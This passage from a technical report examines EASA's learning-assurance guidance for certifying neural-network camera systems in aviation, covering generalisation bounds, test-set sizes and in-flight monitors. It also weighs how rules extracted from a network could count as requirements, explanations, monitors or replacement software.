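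EASA describes the first project as a major step towards learning assurance. The full definition of learning assurance in Issue 02 requires evidence that engineers corrected training errors and that the network generalises. It also requires the network to withstand difficult conditions and to meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance". The wording about performance departs considerably from DO-178C, because a network may fail on a stated share of inputs, whereas a conventional requirement is either met or not.

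### Images for a declared domain

The evidence begins with two descriptions of the conditions in which the system will work. The operational domain covers the whole system and includes conditions such as weather and geography. The operational design domain refines it for the learned component and adds properties that affect the images, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. It can also record dependencies, for instance that a certain kind of glare occurs only when the sun is low.

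Engineers can check whether a dataset is complete by dividing the domain into boxes and counting the images in each. Suppose a landing system's domain has ten ranges of distance, five of sideways angle, five of vertical angle, five of sun height and four of visibility. This gives 10 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 5,000 boxes, so a hundred images per box would require 500,000 in total. A sixth property with five ranges would raise that total to 2.5 million.

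EASA asks for less in testing. It suggests evaluating performance for every pair of properties, such as each distance with each sun height. The example has 325 pairs, and 50 well-chosen combinations of conditions can cover them all. This is manageable, but it leaves 4,950 boxes untested. A fault that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a distant runway, a low sun and thin haze, could easily be in one of them.

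Some properties cannot be handled this way. EASA acknowledges that nobody can list every possible background in an image. It describes a method from the first Daedalean project in which a separate function estimates the probability that a dataset comes from the intended domain. This function can detect a dataset full of the wrong scenery, but if engineers train it, they also need evidence that it works.

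### How loose a generalisation bound can be

Engineers also have to show that good results on known images will carry over to new ones. EASA's objective LM-04 asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". If E_in is the network's error rate on its training data and E_out its error rate in operation, the generalisation gap is the difference between them:

G = |E_out − E_in|

A bound states that G is below some tolerance ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The example in EASA's paper is

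G < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a type of model is. For a model that sorts inputs into two classes, d is the largest number of inputs for which the model could learn every possible assignment of labels. A model that could learn any labels at all may have memorised its examples, so a high d weakens the guarantee.

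For large networks, d is typically at least about as large as the number of weights. The runway detector described at the start has several million weights, so assuming d = 1 million is generous to it. With δ = 5%, the formula gives:

| Training images | Largest gap the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 83 percentage points |
| 10 million | 55 |
| 100 million | 23 |
| 1 billion | 8.7 |
| 124 billion | 1 |

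Under this bound, a network that gets 1% of 10 million training images wrong could therefore get 56% of new images wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin. Reducing the bound on the gap between these error rates to one percentage point would require nearly 400 years of recording at ten images a second. The network may generalise very well in practice, but the bound cannot show this because it has to hold for every network of that type, including those that memorise their training images. EASA agrees that such bounds are often too large to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data.

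Its alternative is to set complexity aside and measure errors on a separate test set. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of independent test images n needed to show, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, that the true error rate is no more than ε above the measured one:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

A margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 test images, which is realistic. This is enough only if engineers use the test set once. If they test 100 networks on it and keep the best, the same guarantee takes about 38,000 images.

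Both bounds, like fidelity, describe averages, so a system with a 1% error rate may make all of its errors on images taken in haze. Neither bound applies to conditions missing from the images.

### Disturbances and monitors

EASA distinguishes stability tests from robustness tests. Stability tests (LM-12) add disturbances that occur in normal use, such as sensor noise, across the whole design domain. Robustness tests (LM-13) use adverse conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera, as well as images from outside the domain and images altered to deceive the network.

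Solvers could help with robustness. EASA calls formal methods promising but notes that current ones appear "limited to local evaluations". For some image networks, solvers can already produce proofs about small changes to a single photograph, which are local in this sense. EASA also suggests that engineers use solvers to find images that make the network fail and add them to the training data.

Because no test covers everything, the system has to watch itself in flight. Four objectives deal with this:

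| Objective | What the system must be able to do | What this might mean for a landing camera |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | indicate how confident it is in the output | attach a margin of error to the runway's position |
| EXP-05 | check that inputs lie within the design domain | detect an image that is too dark |
| EXP-06 | check that outputs stay within performance limits | detect a runway that jumps sideways between images |
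| EXP-07 | check that confidence stays within its limits | stop the guidance when the margin grows too wide |

The examples in the last column are illustrative. EXP-05 is harder to meet than it looks because it covers the distribution of inputs as well as their range. An hour's flight in rare but permitted light may stay within every range and still differ from the mix of conditions in which engineers measured the error rate.

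If the evidence still leaves too much risk, EASA suggests monitoring the network's output and switching to a conventional backup when something is wrong. It concedes that engineers may not always be able to explain the "AI black box" well enough, and that a strong backup could compensate for this.

### What can be certified today

The concept paper is guidance without legal force, though EASA can refer to it when agreeing the conditions for an individual project. For now, EASA will accept learned components only at levels C and D, and networks that learn without labels only at level D. A camera system that shows landing guidance to a pilot who remains in control might fit within these limits, but one that lands the aircraft by itself probably would not, because a failure close to the ground could be catastrophic.

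Another clause forbids reducing the assurance level of items inside a learned component. This could affect the runway sign reader, which reached level C with two level D networks and a monitor that compares them. If EASA counted the three parts as one component, the clause would seem to rule out the design.

Neither Daedalean project led directly to a certificate. Cima and colleagues report that the company was working with the avionics manufacturers Honeywell and Avidyne to bring a product to market. In a September 2026 overview for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) described AI assistance for aircrew as still "being explored" and named no certified camera system for landing or traffic detection.

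EASA is preparing binding rules for AI in aviation. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, was published in November 2025. It sets general specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the EU's AI Act. It covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. According to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), the comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this work on Issue 02, so the objectives described here will probably remain in some form.

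In June 2026, EASA also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post summarising the opening chapters, reports that under the proposal, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where failure would be catastrophic. This could help camera systems.

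The industry standard meant to supply the methods, ED-324 (SAE's ARP6983), is still a draft and, like EASA's guidance, stops at level C. In the meantime, applicants know what they have to show but must propose their own methods for showing it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, points out that there are no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives.

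In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes AI that engineers freeze before use from AI that keeps learning in service, and says it wants to start with low-risk applications. EASA takes much the same view, and its Issue 02 accepts only frozen models. Both regulators look to industry standards for detailed methods. But EASA has published detailed objectives and is turning them into regulation, while the FAA's roadmap states principles and leaves most details to standards and individual projects. The FAA also warns against describing AI in human terms, whereas EASA writes of "human-AI teaming".

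Neither regulator's position depends on extracted rules. An applicant could still offer them as evidence, and how much they would count toward certification depends on how the applicant uses them.

### Rules as requirements

Under Issue 02, engineers should write requirements for the learned component before training (DA-02), have experts validate them (DA-07) and test the trained network against them (LM-10). A rule extracted from the finished network comes too late to be one of these requirements. It also describes what the network does, so testing the network against it would be circular.

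An extracted rule can still lead engineers to add a requirement. Suppose they extract the rule in the invented runway example, "converging edges with painted stripes mean a runway". A reviewer would notice that the rule also fits motorways. The engineers could then add the requirement "the network must not report a motorway as a runway", collect images of motorways and test the network on them. The certification credit would come from the new requirement and the tests, not from the rule.

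EASA's category of derived requirements might admit some extracted rules directly. These requirements arise during development and may have no parent among the higher-level requirements. Engineers have to validate them and pass them to the safety assessment (DA-08 and DA-09). This route is an inference, because rule extraction is not among the activities the paper lists as producing derived requirements. Prophecy's condition on neuron 27 would probably fail validation anyway, because no expert could say whether it is correct.

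An applicant can also meet EASA's traceability objective without extracting any rules. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA treats the operational domain and the design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers have to show only that an output occurred within conditions for which they have evidence, not which requirement produced it. The perception requirement that researchers derived from TaxiNet's controller fits EASA's objectives better than rules taken from the network, because it starts from what keeps the aircraft safe, and DA-02 asks for such safety requirements.

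Proved rules have a more promising use after training. Under objective IMP-06, engineers should show that converting the network for the aircraft's computer has not damaged its defined properties, and EASA expects this to require special methods such as formal proof. Engineers could prove rules for the trained network with a solver, then prove them again for the converted one. The rules would not need to be readable, because engineers would only be checking whether they still hold. EASA doesn't mention extracted rules in this objective, but they would fit its wording.

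The solver might then need tool qualification, since some solvers in the 2025 competition reported false rules as proved. According to EASA's 2026 overview, AI-based tools may not need qualification if their users fully and independently verify the outputs. By the same logic, a solver might not need it if another program checks its proofs.

### Rules as explanations

Under EXP-03, applicants should identify and document methods that give engineers, certifiers and accident investigators the explanations they need. Under EXP-02, these explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, reveal remaining bias and support the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour.

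EASA's examples for camera networks include three common methods:

- A saliency map colours the pixels that most influenced an output.
- Filter visualisation produces pictures of the patterns to which parts of the network respond.
- Local approximation fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input.

EASA's examples don't include rule extraction, but EASA calls them illustrative, and a decision tree fitted around one image would be a local approximation. Since Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer also think rule extraction has a role, extracted rules would very likely earn credit under EXP-03.

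Extracted rules arguably deserve more credit than saliency maps. If a map highlights the runway's edges, a reviewer learns which part of the image influenced the network's output but has no statement to test. The rule "if the threshold markings are visible, the network reports a runway" predicts the output for every image with visible markings, so an engineer can measure its precision and look for exceptions.

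EXP-03 sets no minimum fidelity, so an applicant could satisfy its literal wording by documenting a surrogate tree that matches the network on 85% of images. EASA is stricter about explanations shown to pilots during a flight. EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that each one is valid, but it also sets no numerical threshold. Certifiers should ask applicants to report fidelity in both cases, and to report it separately for the network's errors, where surrogate trees tend to do worse.

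EASA's treatment of surrogate models is a useful precedent for extracting a tree from a network. The paper uses the term for learned models that imitate slower physical simulations, whereas an extracted tree imitates a learned model, but the same reasoning applies. EASA asks applicants for the accuracy of the model being imitated (SU-01) and asks them to document and reduce the extra uncertainty that imitation introduces (SU-02), because the copy is "another step away from reality". For a tree that describes a runway detector, this would mean reporting both how often the detector is wrong about the runway and how often the tree is wrong about the detector.

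The last of the three goals is the hardest to reach, because a rule with 100% precision on the images it covers is no evidence about unintended behaviour on the others. Proved rules that together covered the whole design domain would show whether the network has any unintended behaviour there, but no method in this field comes close to producing them for a camera network. EASA treats learning assurance as a precondition for explanations, so rules could add to the data and test evidence but not replace it.

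### Rules as monitors

Extracted rules are most promising as monitors, because EXP-04 to EXP-07 require monitoring but don't specify the method. TaxiNet's monitor, which roughly halved the modelled risk of leaving the taxiway, shows how this could work.

A rule could also supply the confidence needed to meet EXP-04. If its conclusion held on 960 of 1,000 independent test images, engineers could claim about 95% confidence in that conclusion for new images the rule covers, provided they come from the same conditions. This figure is based on measurement, one of the two bases EASA accepts.

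EXP-05 is a worse fit because Prophecy's trees cannot detect when an image is unlike any in the training data. A monitor for the design domain would need something closer to Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka's store of known activation patterns, as well as direct checks on properties such as brightness.

A more basic problem is that rules over activations aren't independent of the network, because they use its own neurons. If haze keeps the runway from registering in the early layers, the later neurons that the rules depend on won't register it either. EASA says the safety assessment may require a monitor and backup to be independent of the network when they have to compensate for weak evidence about it. EASA doesn't discuss monitors based on activations, but a certifier would have reason to accept one as a source of confidence and not as the final safeguard. A check against a different sensor,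 such as satellite navigation, would be more independent.

A monitor whose rules come from data is also a learned component, so engineers would presumably have to show that its training images were complete and test it on images it had not seen. These checks seem necessary, because the monitor for photographs missed 26% of errors even after its developers balanced the training data.

### Rules as replacement software

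If engineers discard the network and use only the extracted rules in flight, DO-178C seems to apply as it does to any other program. Issue 02 supports part of this, since IMP-05 lets engineers follow the existing software guidance for the code that runs a learned model. That guidance is AMC 20-115D, through which EASA recognises the European version of DO-178C.

Whether learning assurance also applies to an extracted tree is an open question. EASA's paper refers to decision trees as learning algorithms and defines traditional software as software without a learned model. A tree extracted by VIPER has thresholds learned from a network's behaviour, so on a literal reading it is a learned model, however readable it is. Its developers would then have to provide evidence about data, generalisation and the design domain, and the limit to levels C and D would apply.

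There is a good argument against this reading when the tree is small. An engineer could write and justify a requirement for each of the few dozen nodes in the tree that plays toy Pong, and somebody else could review them. The tree would then satisfy requirements that people understand and defend, and its origin would matter no more than whether a programmer found an idea in a textbook or by experiment. The argument fails for the running robot's tree, which has 9,757 nodes, because nobody could honestly justify each threshold. The answer should depend on whether reviewers can defend the rules without appealing to the network. This criterion is an inference from the purpose of the standards, and EASA's text does not state it.

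According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's proposed Issue 03 distinguishes "logic- and knowledge-based" systems from ordinary rule-based programs. People write every rule of an ordinary program into the code and can trace it, whereas a knowledge-based system uses a reasoning engine to draw conclusions that nobody wrote down in advance from a store of facts and rules. EASA therefore wants additional assurance for the knowledge and the reasoning. Systems that combine this approach with machine learning count as hybrid AI and also fall within the scope of Issue 03.

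Applied to systems described earlier, the distinction might work out as follows. The last column is an inference.

| System | Source of the rules | What applies them | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept network with a hand-coded stop rule | people | ordinary code | learned component plus conventional software |
| Driving model in DeepProbLog | people | reasoning engine | hybrid AI |
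| NeSyFOLD's road program | learned from images | logic interpreter | hybrid AI |
| VIPER's tree for toy Pong | learned from a network | ordinary code | machine learning, unless reviewers adopt each rule as a requirement |

The first two rows show that the same stop rule could face different demands depending on the software that executes it. This is partly because an engineer can test the handful of outcomes of a single "if" statement, while a reasoning engine with hundreds of rules can combine them in ways nobody anticipated. For a short rule, though, a developer would have good reason to avoid the engine and write the code by hand.

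EASA reported in Issue 02 that high safety standards were leading some applicants to return to knowledge-based methods. The benefit for a camera system would be limited, because a landing system with perfect rules would still need a network to find the runway, and that network would need its own data, testing and monitoring. If an undetected error in the network could cause a catastrophe, the function would remain outside what EASA currently accepts, even if engineers had carefully proved the rules.
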